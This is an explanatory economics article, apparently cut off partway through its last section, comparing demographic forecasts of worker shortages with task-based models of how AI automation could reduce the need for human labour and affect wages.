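# Could advanced AI make human labour unnecessary, and how does that question differ from demographic forecasting?

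## How many workers there will be, and how many are needed

Demographers project how many people a country will have, and official forecasters use those projections to estimate how many workers there will be. Economists who study automation ask how much of an economy's work machines could take over, and what would then happen to output and wages. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has connected these two fields of research, because a machine that could do any job would affect every forecast in which fewer people means less output.

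The press warns both that there will be too few workers and that there will be too few jobs. On 7 September 2026 the Washington Post ran a column on America's coming population decline by Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Eberstadt had written in an earlier report, quoted by Deseret News (2026), that the country is "not well positioned to pass the 'stress test'" of depopulation. A day after the column, the economist Dean Baker (2026) replied in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* that most stories at the time were about AI taking all the jobs, which would leave no work for people who want it. Baker argued that Eberstadt's worry and the predicted end of jobs cannot both be right, yet nobody involved seemed to notice. Baker does not believe the AI alarm either, and trusts studies that put AI's likely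 effect on productivity below that of the technology boom of 1995 to 2005.

There are other examples like Baker's. RealClearPolitics' *Depopulation Forces Hard Choices. We're Not Prepared* (2026) notes that The New York Times, which Baker lists among the outlets that carry fears about jobs, published a warning about depopulation by Michael Geruso in November. CBS News' *The U.S. labor market may soon face a new crisis*, from July 2026, says in its first sentence that workers are afraid of AI, while the demographer Steven Ruggles expects a severe labour shortage within 10 to 15 years. Elon Musk has voiced both fears himself. Hou (2021) reported his warning that "there are not enough people", and Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years.

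Some writers try to settle the matter, usually in favour of demography. The labour economist David Autor wrote, as Fortune (2024) reported, that rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". The World Economic Forum's *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market*, an April 2026 article whose author speaks for the hiring companies Recruit and Indeed, argues similarly that ageing places a natural limit on unemployment, because fewer newcomers are looking for jobs. This effect is real but small. According to the Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), underlying growth in the US labour force fell from 1.2 per cent in 2023 to almost nothing in 2026. A change of about one percentage point a year would do little to offset a large and sudden fall in the need for workers. The argument therefore also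 requires that no such fall is coming, and for this the article relies on Indeed's finding that current generative AI cannot fully replace any job, which is evidence about the systems of early 2026 but not about their successors.

The British commentator Mark E. Thomas disagrees in *Schrodinger's Jobs* (2026), arguing that a real shortage of workers would push pay up sharply, whereas British wages after inflation are below their 2007 level. Wages are a fair test of whether a shortage exists now, although weak productivity growth can also hold them down even when workers are scarce. They are a poor test of the forecasts, because most of the ageing has yet to happen. The UK's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), projects in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that the ratio of people above state pension age to younger adults will pass 40 per cent by 2075,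 after staying near 30 per cent since the 1970s.

Baker's logic is sound for one economy, at one date, with all work added together. It is weaker across different dates, since a country could be short of workers in 2035 and have too many in 2050, and across occupations, since hospitals can fail to fill posts while software firms stop hiring. Mostly, though, one camp is making claims about the supply of workers and the other about how far production depends on them.

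### Four meanings of "unnecessary"

The claim that AI could make labour unnecessary can mean at least four things. It can mean that machines could do every task, that they could do those tasks more cheaply than people, that output could grow without more workers, or that nobody would have to work for an income. Each of these can be true while the next is false. A task here is a unit of work that can go to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks.

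AI that can do a job may still cost more than a person. In economic models, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people do for pay, and compute is the computing capacity that runs it, which the models treat as a form of capital. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), defines AGI more precisely: for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute is enough to replicate what a person does. That amount could still be large. If an hour of plumbing took $200 worth of computing and robotics, and a plumber charged $60, customers would still hire the plumber even though a machine could do the work. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this kind of problem when she told Fortune that robots remain stubbornly expensive. She expects full-scale automation eventually but doubts Musk's timetable.

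Even if machines can do every task at a lower price than people, output will not necessarily grow. Suppose the supply of chips and electricity has stopped rising. Once every chip is in use, output can rise only if somebody adds chips, finds better methods or brings in more people. Restrepo therefore treats growth in compute as a separate premise from the arrival of AGI.

An economy can grow without adding workers while most adults still work. The OBR expects no average growth in the UK workforce over the next 50 years, but it expects output to grow by 1.5 per cent a year, enough to double over that period. Nearly all of that growth comes from higher productivity. About 61 per cent of people aged 16 and over are still expected to be in work throughout the next three decades. This does not require AGI, because productivity growth has always allowed economies to produce more without adding workers.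 Producing without any workers at all would be new, and public debate often confuses the two.

Whether people need a job to live depends on who owns the machines and what governments do with the proceeds. Musk has suggested a "universal high income" without explaining how it would work, and Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, told Fortune that the political will for a basic income is a separate problem from the need for one. In Restrepo's model, people who own no capital would still need a job even when machines can do everything. Wages would stay above zero, but the share of national income that goes to workers would shrink towards zero.

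### The arithmetic of output

Forecasts of a worker shortage usually start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, equals:

population × working-age share × participation rate × hours per worker × output per hour

The participation rate is the share of a group that is working or looking for work. US and British statisticians usually apply it to everyone aged 16 and over, including pensioners. A stricter version also excludes the unemployed, who make up about 4 per cent of the UK labour force in the OBR's projection. In a country of 100 million people, 80 million of them 16 or older, a participation rate of 60 per cent gives 48 million workers. If each works 1,600 hours a year, the labour input is 76.8 billion hours. If labour productivity, the output per hour, is $50, GDP is $3.84 trillion.

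For small changes, the growth rates of the factors add up, so different combinations of them can produce the same total growth. The Federal Reserve splits the growth of potential GDP, the output an economy can sustain, into employment and productivity. In 1971 potential GDP grew by 3.2 per cent, of which employment contributed 2.8 percentage points. In 2026 its growth is just under 1.5 per cent, nearly all of it from productivity.

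Baker's *The Running Out of People Story* argues that the effect of productivity growth far outweighs that of demographic change. China had 3.4 people of working age for every person over 60 in 2023, and the ratio is projected to fall to 1.25 by 2050. Baker supposes that each retired person consumes 80 per cent as much as a worker and that taxes on workers pay for all of it. The necessary tax rate then rises from 19 to 39 per cent. But if productivity grows by 4.5 per cent a year, output per worker in 2050 is 328 per cent of its 2023 level, and a worker's after-tax income is still nearly two and a half times its 2023 level. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 4.5 per cent growth rate. Baker concedes that economists have a terrible record of predicting productivity and that its growth can stall for years.

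The identity cannot show how one factor responds to another; economists need a theory of production for that. *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group, states that slower labour force growth "necessarily" slows GDP growth, but that follows only if output per hour does not react, and it may well react. In one simulation, the OBR gave the British economy of 2025 the age structure it expects for 2075. Average hours worked fell by nearly 8 per cent, but capital per unit of labour rose by more than a tenth, which made each hour more productive. GDP per person fell by 5 per cent.

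### Whether output depends on workers

A production function is a formula that calculates output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology in use. A common version, the Cobb–Douglas function, is *Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*, where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. The term *A* is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It differs from output per hour, which also rises when workers get more machines.

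The Cobb–Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as machines, can replace another, such as labour, is always 1. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, an elasticity of 1 fixes the labour share at *1−α* whatever happens to technology, and economists later adopted a more general function that lets the elasticity take other values.

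How much hangs on this number is clearest in a toy economy. It has one unit of labour and one of machines, it produces one unit of output, and workers and machine owners each receive half. Then the number of machines rises to nine and nothing else changes. The general function gives these results, if each input earns what its last unit adds to output:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 9 machines and 1 worker | Wage (0.5 at the start) | Labour share | Output with 9 machines and no worker |
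|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 2.25 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the worker is a bottleneck, an input that limits total output however plentiful the other inputs become. Even a million machines would not raise output above 2. With an elasticity of exactly 1, machines can raise output without limit, but production stops if there are no workers. The economy can run without workers only if the elasticity is above 1.

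The bottom row also shows wages doubling while the labour share halves. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives this more generally for AI. More AI lowers the labour share if and only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but wages start to fall only at a higher elasticity. A falling labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer.

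A single elasticity for a whole economy is crude, since machines may substitute well for people in bookkeeping but not at all in nursing. Newer models treat each task separately and allow it to be done by labour, machines or both. Economists can then use them to examine what happens if the tasks only people can do become fewer or disappear. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that the wage share collapses in this literature only under the assumption of AGI, with machines eventually able to take over every job.

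Much of the disagreement is about where economists should put AI in such a formula. If they treat it as a rise in *A*, growth speeds up but people remain as indispensable as before. The number of people may no longer matter for output if they instead treat AI as able to replace *L*.

### Where the need for labour enters a forecast

A population projection does not estimate what people will do with their time or whether employers will want their labour. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, bases its population projections on rates of fertility, mortality and net immigration. The CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) uses these rates to project a US population of 349 million in 2026 and 364 million in 2056.

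The need for labour enters at the next step, when the CBO uses the population aged 16 and over to estimate the labour force and potential GDP. Its growth model, described in CBO (2025), follows the tradition of the economist Robert Solow and combines the potential labour force, capital services and total factor productivity. Solow's original model used the Cobb–Douglas function, the middle row of the table, in which output is zero without workers. This describes every economy so far reasonably well, but it is an assumption about technology that counts of births and deaths cannot confirm.

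One can therefore accept every figure in a population projection and reject the output forecast that economists build on it, or the reverse. Baker points out that projections made in 2000 missed China's 2025 population by a fair margin. That is a good reason to distrust a headcount for 2100, but it isn't evidence about what machines will be able to do by then.

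## How demographic forecasts get from births to workers and output

An official forecast of output in 2050 starts with a count of the people alive today. Demographers project that count forward year by year. Forecasters then estimate how many people of each age will work, and use a production function to estimate gross domestic product from the number of workers. The population projection is the most reliable part, since most of the workers of 2045 are already alive.

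### Counting people

Statistical offices project population with the cohort-component method. A cohort is everybody born in the same year, and the components are births, deaths and migration. Suppose a country has 500,000 people aged 40. If two in every thousand die within a year, 499,000 remain, and if 3,000 more people of that age arrive than leave, there will be 502,000 people aged 41 a year later. Demographers repeat this for every age, usually with separate rates for men and women. To project births, they multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age. For example, 250,000 women aged 30 with a rate of 90 births per thousand have 22,500 babies. They then add up the births for all ages, and the new population becomes the starting point for the next year.

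The method is bookkeeping, so its errors come from the rates put into it. An error in the birth rate takes at least 16 years to reach the labour force and then compounds, because children who were forecast but not born will not have children of their own. An error in migration affects the labour force almost at once, since many migrants arrive ready to work. A forecast of the number of workers in 2040 is much more reliable than one of total population in 2100, provided that governments do not change their immigration rules much.

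Demographers usually acknowledge these limits openly. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, describes its projections as illustrations and holds its long-term rates constant for much of the period. It also publishes variants with higher or lower rates, but attaches no probabilities to them. The ONS explains that it does not try to predict the effects of political and economic change, so its projections include no estimate of AI's effects.

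The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the current edition of the standard global projection, gives an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak this century, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. It projects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), a copy of the UN's press release. The figure for 2100 is 700 million lower than the UN projected ten years before. The working-age population, counted as people aged 18 to 69, is projected to peak sooner, in 2075, according to The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site.

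The United Nations projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). But it expects 126 countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States, to keep growing until at least 2054.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University think the global figures are much too high. Their August 2026 paper predicts that the world's population will peak at only 9 billion, in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that women worldwide now have at most 2.2 children on average, roughly the number needed for one generation to replace the last. They also find that fertility is still trending down in 219 countries and territories and has not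 clearly levelled off in any. Because this dispute is about future births, it matters a great deal for forecasts of 2100 but has little effect on forecasts of the number of workers in 2040.

### From people to workers

Forecasters next multiply the number of people at each age by the participation rate for that age. If 84 per cent of 41-year-olds work or look for work, the 502,000 people in the example supply about 422,000 workers. The overall rate can fall even if the rate at each age stays the same, because an ageing population has a larger share of people at ages when few work. For this reason, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that US participation will fall from 62.5 per cent in 2025 to 61.9 per cent in 2036.

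The demographer Steven Ruggles expects a severe labour shortage in the United States. He published the calculation behind this forecast in *The pig in the python* (Ruggles, 2026), which follows the American labour force from 1910 to 2040. The title compares the baby boom, the large generation born after the Second World War, to a meal moving slowly through a snake.

Ruggles starts with the 2024 population and applies the CBO's 2025 death rates and net migration. He groups people by age, sex and whether they were born in the US or abroad, then multiplies each group by its 2024 labour force participation rate. He holds all these rates constant until 2040. His main measure is net entry, the change in the size of the labour force over a decade. It equals the number of people who start working minus the number who retire, die or leave the country.

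In the 1970s net entry was almost 25 million workers. About half of that surge came from the size of the baby-boom cohorts and half from women's rising participation. Immigration produced a second peak after 2000. Net entry has fallen since then, and Ruggles projects that it will drop below zero in the 2030s, so the labour force will shrink. Baby boomers will keep retiring, many of the immigrants who arrived in the 1990s and 2000s will reach retirement age, and fewer young people will replace them because annual births fell by 17 per cent between 2007 and 2024.

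Whether the labour force shrinks or merely stagnates depends on migration. The base case holds net immigration at its 2025 level of 410,000, when immigration enforcement was stricter. Ruggles also tested a case in which net immigration rises to 2.2 million by 2030 and 2.4 million in 2040. This adds 9.7 million people to net entry in the 2030s, enough to turn the decline into growth, though net entry would still be the smallest since the 1930s. Longer lives make almost no difference, because few people die at working age. The CBO, which supplied his death and migration data, projects that labour supply will grow slowly up to 2036, the end of its ten-year forecast (CBO 2026). A weak decade for the American workforce is therefore a fairly safe forecast, but an actual decline is less certain.

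Ruggles expects a labour shortage to raise wages, draw more people into work, lead some to retire later and give firms more reason to automate. The base projection holds participation rates constant, so it excludes the extra workers and later retirements. It is best read as the shortage that would appear if nobody responded to it.

He says only that AI might sharply reduce the demand for workers, and that it is possible, "or even probable", that the demographic change will be large enough to swamp such effects. He gives no calculation for this, but his migration test gives a sense of scale. The 9.7 million extra workers equal just under 5 per cent of the 205 million people aged 18 to 64 he projects for 2040. If AI reduced employers' needs by that many workers during the 2030s, it would matter as much as the difference between very low and very high immigration. Demographic change could well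 swamp an effect of 1 or 2 per cent, but not the loss of a fifth of all jobs.

### Easterlin's failed forecast

Economists have tried to predict wages from the size of generations. In the 1960s Richard Easterlin proposed that people from small cohorts do well because employers compete for them. Relatively few Americans were born during the Depression of the 1930s, and after the war they earned high wages, married early and had many children. Young men's wages began to fall in the early 1970s, just as the larger baby-boom generation was entering the labour market.

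Easterlin measured this by the number of men aged 15 to 29 as a percentage of men aged 30 to 64. The ratio was about to fall because births had dropped after the baby boom. He therefore predicted, in his 1978 presidential address to the Population Association of America, that young men's wages would start rising again by 1984. He expected more marriages, another baby boom, less crime and better school test scores to follow.

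None of the predicted changes happened on schedule. Young men's real wages kept falling after 1984, recovered somewhat in the 1990s, and reached their lowest point in 2015, at 25 per cent below their 1973 level. The median wage of young women was about the same in 2014 as in 1973. Marriage rates fell sharply, and crime kept rising until the early 1990s.

Easterlin correctly predicted that fewer young Americans would enter the labour force between 1980 and 2010. According to Ruggles, his mistake was to assume that young men competed for jobs only with other young men of the time. Easterlin left out women because they mostly worked in different occupations, and he thought that many immigrants did not compete with American workers either. He also gave little weight to retirement, reasoning that a beginner does not compete for the job of someone about to leave. But women entered nearly every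 occupation, immigration surged, and the baby boomers stayed in their jobs for another forty years.

Ruggles replaces Easterlin's ratio with an index of employment competition. He subtracts the labour force of fifty years earlier from the current labour force, then divides the result by the current working-age population. For example, if the labour force grew from 80 to 160 million over fifty years and the country now has 200 million people aged 18 to 64, the index is 40 per cent. Fifty years covers most careers, so a large generation keeps the index high until it retires. The index was low from 1940 to 1970, while young people's wages were rising, then rose and stayed high until 2015.

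Ruggles's index fits the record much better than Easterlin's ratio, but Ruggles built it with four more decades of wage data. Since 1940 young people's wages have had one long rise, one long slump and a recent upturn, a pattern that other slow-moving trends would also match. Unions weakened, trade expanded and factories mechanised during the slump, and Ruggles accepts that these changes made things worse for young workers. The 2030s will be the first real test of the index as a forecasting tool. Easterlin's case shows that a forecaster can know how many 25-year-olds there will be and still wrongly predict whether their wages will rise or fall.

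### From workers to output

The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions and Projection Methodologies* (2023) sets out how officials project the output of every EU country up to 2070. They use a Cobb–Douglas function with constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and they keep the labour share at 0.65 for the whole period. In the notation used earlier, the formula is

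*Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65*

Here *L* is total hours worked. Officials derive it from the population projections of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and from a Commission model of participation. In growth rates, the formula becomes

growth of output = growth of *A* + 0.35 × growth of capital + 0.65 × growth of labour

The Commission still has to decide how fast *A* (total factor productivity) and capital will grow. It assumes that growth in *A* will converge on 0.8 per cent a year in every country by 2070. The previous edition, from 2021, used 1 per cent, and officials lowered the figure because productivity growth had been slowing for decades. The Commission assumes faster growth for a while in poorer countries, up to 1.5 per cent a year, as they catch up with richer ones.

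Capital follows a rule. From 2042 onwards it grows at the rate of labour plus the growth of *A* divided by 0.65. If one puts this into the equation above, the shares cancel out and leave

long-run growth of output = growth of labour + (growth of *A* ÷ 0.65)

With *A* growing by 0.8 per cent a year, the last term is 1.2 per cent, which is the long-run growth rate of output per hour. If hours worked fall by 0.2 per cent a year, output grows by 1.0 per cent a year. Investment does not drive long-run growth here, because the rule makes capital follow labour and technology.

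For the EU, the Commission projects average economic growth of 1.3 per cent a year between 2022 and 2070. Rising output per hour adds 1.4 percentage points and falling hours worked subtract 0.2 (the figures do not sum exactly because of rounding). In Latvia, an extreme case, hours worked fall by 1.0 per cent a year, a total drop of more than a third by 2070. But output per hour rises by 2.1 per cent a year, so the economy still grows by around 70 per cent over the period.

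All of this depends on how *A* grows, as Baker's arithmetic for China did. The Commission projects that growth in *A* will rise from 0.7 per cent a year in the 2020s to about 1 per cent in the 2030s, but acknowledges that the outcome could be worse. Pinkus and Kirkegaard (2025), in *The macroeconomic impact of ageing, EU immigration policy and pension expenditures*, a working paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, expect it to slow instead. In the Commission's scenarios with faster and slower productivity growth, EU output grows by 1.4 and 1.1 per cent a year respectively. Even in the faster scenario, long-run growth of output per hour is 1.5 per cent, which is well within historical experience, so neither scenario tests the effects of a radical change in technology.

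The European Commission's *2027 Ageing Report. Underlying Assumptions & Projection Methodologies* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, provides new inputs for 2025 to 2080. Officials will use them for the pension and health spending projections due in spring 2027. The labour share of 0.65 and the 0.8 per cent target given above come from the 2024 edition.

The outlook for labour is much the same in the new edition. The European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026) projects that the population will peak at 453 million in 2029 and fall to 445 million by 2050. It expects more women and older people to work, but not enough to offset the loss of working-age people. Ferreira's newspaper report on the new figures, *Portugal vai perder 1,4 milhões de trabalhadores até 2080* (2026), adds that the share of people aged 65 to 69 in the EU labour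 force will double by 2080, and that Portugal will have 1.4 million fewer workers by then, even with a retirement age of 69.7. The Commission's separate report on demographic change projects an EU population of 398.8 million in 2100 and concludes that migration can slow population ageing but cannot reverse it, according to Xinhua's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long decline* (2026).

### What happens if the workforce halves

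The Commission's formula also shows how a drastic loss of workers would affect a conventional economy. Suppose labour, capital and output all start at 100, and half the workers then disappear overnight while every machine and building remains.

| Stage | Labour | Capital | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half the workers gone, capital fixed | 50 | 100 | 64 | 127 |
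| Capital has adjusted | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| After 58 years of productivity growth at 1.2% | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If the number of workers halves and the amount of equipment stays the same, output falls by about 36 per cent, because 0.5 to the power of 0.65 is 0.64. Output falls by less than half because each remaining worker has twice as much equipment and produces 27 per cent more. Wages per worker also rise by 27 per cent, since workers still receive 65 per cent of output.

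This does not last, because owners of capital now earn 36 per cent less on each machine and stop replacing some of the machines that wear out. Without technical progress, capital shrinks until each worker has as much of it as before. By then, output has halved along with the workforce. But if productivity grows by 1.2 per cent a year, output per worker doubles in about 58 years, and the economy regains its original size with half the workers.

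Real workforces shrink over decades, and output per worker can grow during that time. If a country's labour input fell by 1.2 per cent a year and output per worker rose at the same rate, total output would stay flat while output per worker doubled in about 58 years. Residents would on average be better off, unless the number of pensioners per worker rose very steeply. The government would find it harder to service old debts, which do not shrink with the population.

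### How the CBO counts AI

American official forecasts now explicitly allow for AI. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026) projects that real GDP, meaning GDP after inflation, will grow by 2.2 per cent in 2026 and by an average of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036. It projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 per cent a year after that. The CBO says growth in the later years reflects both faster productivity growth, as more firms adopt generative AI, and an ageing population, which holds back the supply of labour.

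The CBO's allowance for AI is small. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts it at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, and Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* specifies that the CBO adds it to total factor productivity growth. Over a decade, this raises output by about 1 per cent. In the Commission's formula, with capital fixed, a 1 per cent rise in *A* would offset the loss of roughly 1.5 per cent of the workforce. Third Way also notes that the CBO's previous outlook had average growth of 1.6 per cent and did not highlight generative AI, so the allowance can explain at most half of the upward revision.

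An effect of this size is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty of forecasting. The CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that the growth of nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 per cent a year up to 2036. That range is 24 times as wide as the allowance for AI. According to AEI, the Trump administration expects real growth of 3.0 per cent a year. Officials predicted even higher rates for 2026, and the reporters Lawder and Cowan mention spending on AI data centres among the reasons. The CBO's forecast also reflects economic developments only up to 3 December 2025, so it predates all the AI systems released in 2026.

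The parts of the forecast that the CBO leaves unchanged may matter more than the amount it adds for AI. It projects that unemployment will peak at 4.6 per cent in 2026 and settle at 4.2 per cent in 2032, the rate it regards as normal. Participation falls only because the make-up of the population changes. In this forecast AI makes workers more productive, and everyone it displaces has found other work by the early 2030s.

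### What the forecasts assume about work

Participation is the least stable of the inputs. Consolo, Dias Da Silva and colleagues (2026) at the European Central Bank found that the euro area's labour force reached a record 173 million in 2025, despite an ageing population, because more older people worked and migrants kept arriving. A forecast that held participation rates constant by age would have missed much of this increase.

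The old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over divided by the number of working age, is a poor guide to how many people workers will have to support. Green European Journal's *Fewer but Stronger Workers in an Ageing Europe* points out that this depends on how many people pay into the social security system and how many draw on it. It cites model calculations for Germany and Austria in which high employment and high migration together cut the rise in this economic dependency by more than half.

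So far, participation has mostly surprised forecasters by going up. The models explain it by age, sex, origin and pension rules, all of which affect people's willingness or ability to work. They assume that employers will want these people. If AI reduced that demand, participation would fall at ages where the models project it to hold steady, and a population projection would not show the fall in advance.

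The constant labour share is a strong assumption because it rules out the possibility that automation could lower pay. In the Commission's formula, workers always receive 65 per cent of output, so their hourly pay rises exactly as fast as output per hour. Adding machines can only raise wages, and doubling the capital stock raises them by 27 per cent, whatever the machines do.

The formula lets firms replace workers with machines, but each further worker replaced takes more capital than the last. To keep output constant without technical progress, the economy would need 3.6 times as much capital with half the workers, and around 5,200 times as much with 1 per cent of them. This is plausible for tractors and lathes, which need someone to run them. It would be wrong for a machine that can do a person's whole job, because that machine adds to the supply of labour.

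The CBO counts AI only as a rise in *A*, which also means that output still requires workers. In the Commission's projections, *A* does not respond to ageing either, although some economists find that a shortage of workers prompts firms to automate.

The Commission has good reason to be this cautious. It produces its projections to check whether governments can afford their pension and health systems, and a baseline that assumed machines would take over most work could make almost any pension promise look affordable.

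## How automation takes over tasks, and what happens to wages

The European Commission's formula treats every machine as equipment for a worker, so extra machines always raise wages. Economists who study automation mostly use the task model instead, which Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pascual Restrepo developed from earlier work. In this model, output combines many tasks. For example, to make a car, a firm has to design it, buy the parts, assemble them and weld them. The firm gives each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, since a robot's weld is as good as a welder's. Tasks are harder to substitute for one another, because extra welding cannot make up for a missing design.

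In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) defines the term as machines becoming able to do a task that used to need a person. The displacement effect pushes wages down, because workers who lose the task have to compete for the tasks that remain. The productivity effect pushes wages up, because the task becomes cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do. A machine that does a $20 job for $19 displaces as many people as one that does it for $2, but adds much less to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines with such small savings "so-so" technologies. A firm that replaces a steam engine with an electric motor gets the productivity effect without displacing anyone.

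The task model also implies that an elasticity of substitution estimated from past changes in wages and machine prices is a poor guide to the effects of AI. If the elasticity is below 1, adding more machines of the same kind raises the labour share. But Restrepo shows that automation lowers the labour share of the firms that adopt it whatever the elasticity is, because automation changes which tasks machines can do.

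### Machines take over three tasks out of ten

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 machines and ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. A machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. At first machines can do two of the tasks, so 50 machines work on each, and the workers are spread evenly over the other eight, 12.5 to each. Then machines become able to do three more tasks.

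| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 100 | 147 | 1.38 | 94% |
| 5 of 10 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 of 10 | 200 | 267 | 1.78 | 67% |

Output rises by 36 per cent, because the economy had more machines than it could use well on two tasks. But the wage falls by 28 per cent. Workers now crowd into five tasks, 20 to each, and their share of output has almost halved. Machine owners' total income rises from 9 to 100.

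Each machine now earns more than ten times as much as before, so people have good reason to build more. The wage returns to its original level when there are 143 machines and is 28 per cent higher than that when there are 200, although the labour share is still much lower than it was.

New tasks for people also raise wages. If two new human tasks appear and two of the old machine tasks become obsolete, machines do three tasks out of ten, and the wage is 1.46 even with only 100 machines. This figure excludes any value the new products have for consumers.

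How fast people build machines therefore matters as much as what the machines can do. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a larger model. They suppose that AI affects 30 per cent of tasks, that firms use it in 40 per cent of cases, and that it cuts costs by about 36 per cent in those cases. Total factor productivity then rises by about 3 per cent. If investors supply all the capital firms want at an unchanged return, the average wage is 5.5 per cent higher than it would be without AI. If investors add only 3 per cent more capital for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting it, owners of capital keep much of the gain, and the wage is 1.9 per cent higher. If the supply of capital responds even less, wages fall.

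Economists have long known that automation cannot lower the average wage when the supply of capital is fully elastic and markets are competitive. Restrepo traces the idea to Simon in 1965. However, a particular group's real wages can still fall if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the machines that replace them save little money.

### Why past automation left people employed

Studies of industrial machinery support the displacement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that when a US industry went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its output rose by 12.5 per cent, its employment fell by 6.25 per cent, and its labour share fell by 5 percentage points. They also found that robots, specialised software and machinery built for specific jobs together account for half of the fall in labour shares across US industries between 1987 and 2016.

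Such comparisons between industries cannot show what happened to wages in the whole economy, because the productivity effect also benefits workers in other industries. Using their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation has raised the overall US wage level by about 6 per cent since 1980. That is a small gain for four decades, and inequality rose sharply over the same period because workers without college degrees lost most of the automated tasks.

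New kinds of work made up for many of the lost tasks. Autor, Chin and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. New work also pays better than additional work in existing occupations, because it requires expertise that few people have yet.

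People have kept their jobs because investment made machines plentiful, better machines made the remaining human work more productive, and new tasks replaced many of the old ones. The task model doesn't guarantee that this will continue. Acemoglu and Restrepo built it to explain an economy in which machines do some of the tasks, and we need further assumptions to predict what happens when machines can do nearly all of them.

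### Korinek and Suh's model

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, then both at the University of Virginia, studied that case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divide work into pieces much smaller than those in official job descriptions. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing a slide, decoding a student's question and noticing a puzzled face. They rank these pieces by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to do them. This ranking often differs from how hard people find the work. A machine can add two numbers with a single operation but needs a great deal of computation to recognise objects, which people do without effort.

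A frontier in this ranking separates the tasks machines can do, which lie below it, from the tasks only people can do. It advances at a constant exponential rate, an assumption Korinek and Suh base on the long-running growth of computing power.

They do not count new tasks as a separate force, because in their view a new job only recombines smaller tasks that people could already do. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. If they are right, new jobs protect workers only while machines cannot do those smaller tasks. The record of new work since 1940 does not contradict this, because there were many such tasks that machines could not do throughout that period.

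Labour keeps its scarcity value in this model as long as

machines per worker > automated tasks ÷ tasks only people can do

where one machine is the amount of capital that does one person's work. If machines can do half of all tasks, the economy needs more than one machine per worker. If they can do 99 per cent, it needs more than 99. Below the threshold there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so some people work alongside them in those tasks, and no employer will pay a person more than it pays for a machine. The second row of the table above is exactly at the threshold, which is why the wage there is 1, the same as a machine earns.

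If the number of machines per worker stays fixed, wages first rise with automation and then fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks are very hard to substitute for each other. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Once machines can do around 83 per cent of tasks, wages drop by about 85 per cent. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that automation will keep benefiting workers.

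### The race between automation and investment

Automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the additional capital per worker raises wages. Whether wages rise or fall in the long run depends on whether capital grows faster than automation spreads to new tasks, and on whether automation eventually reaches every task.

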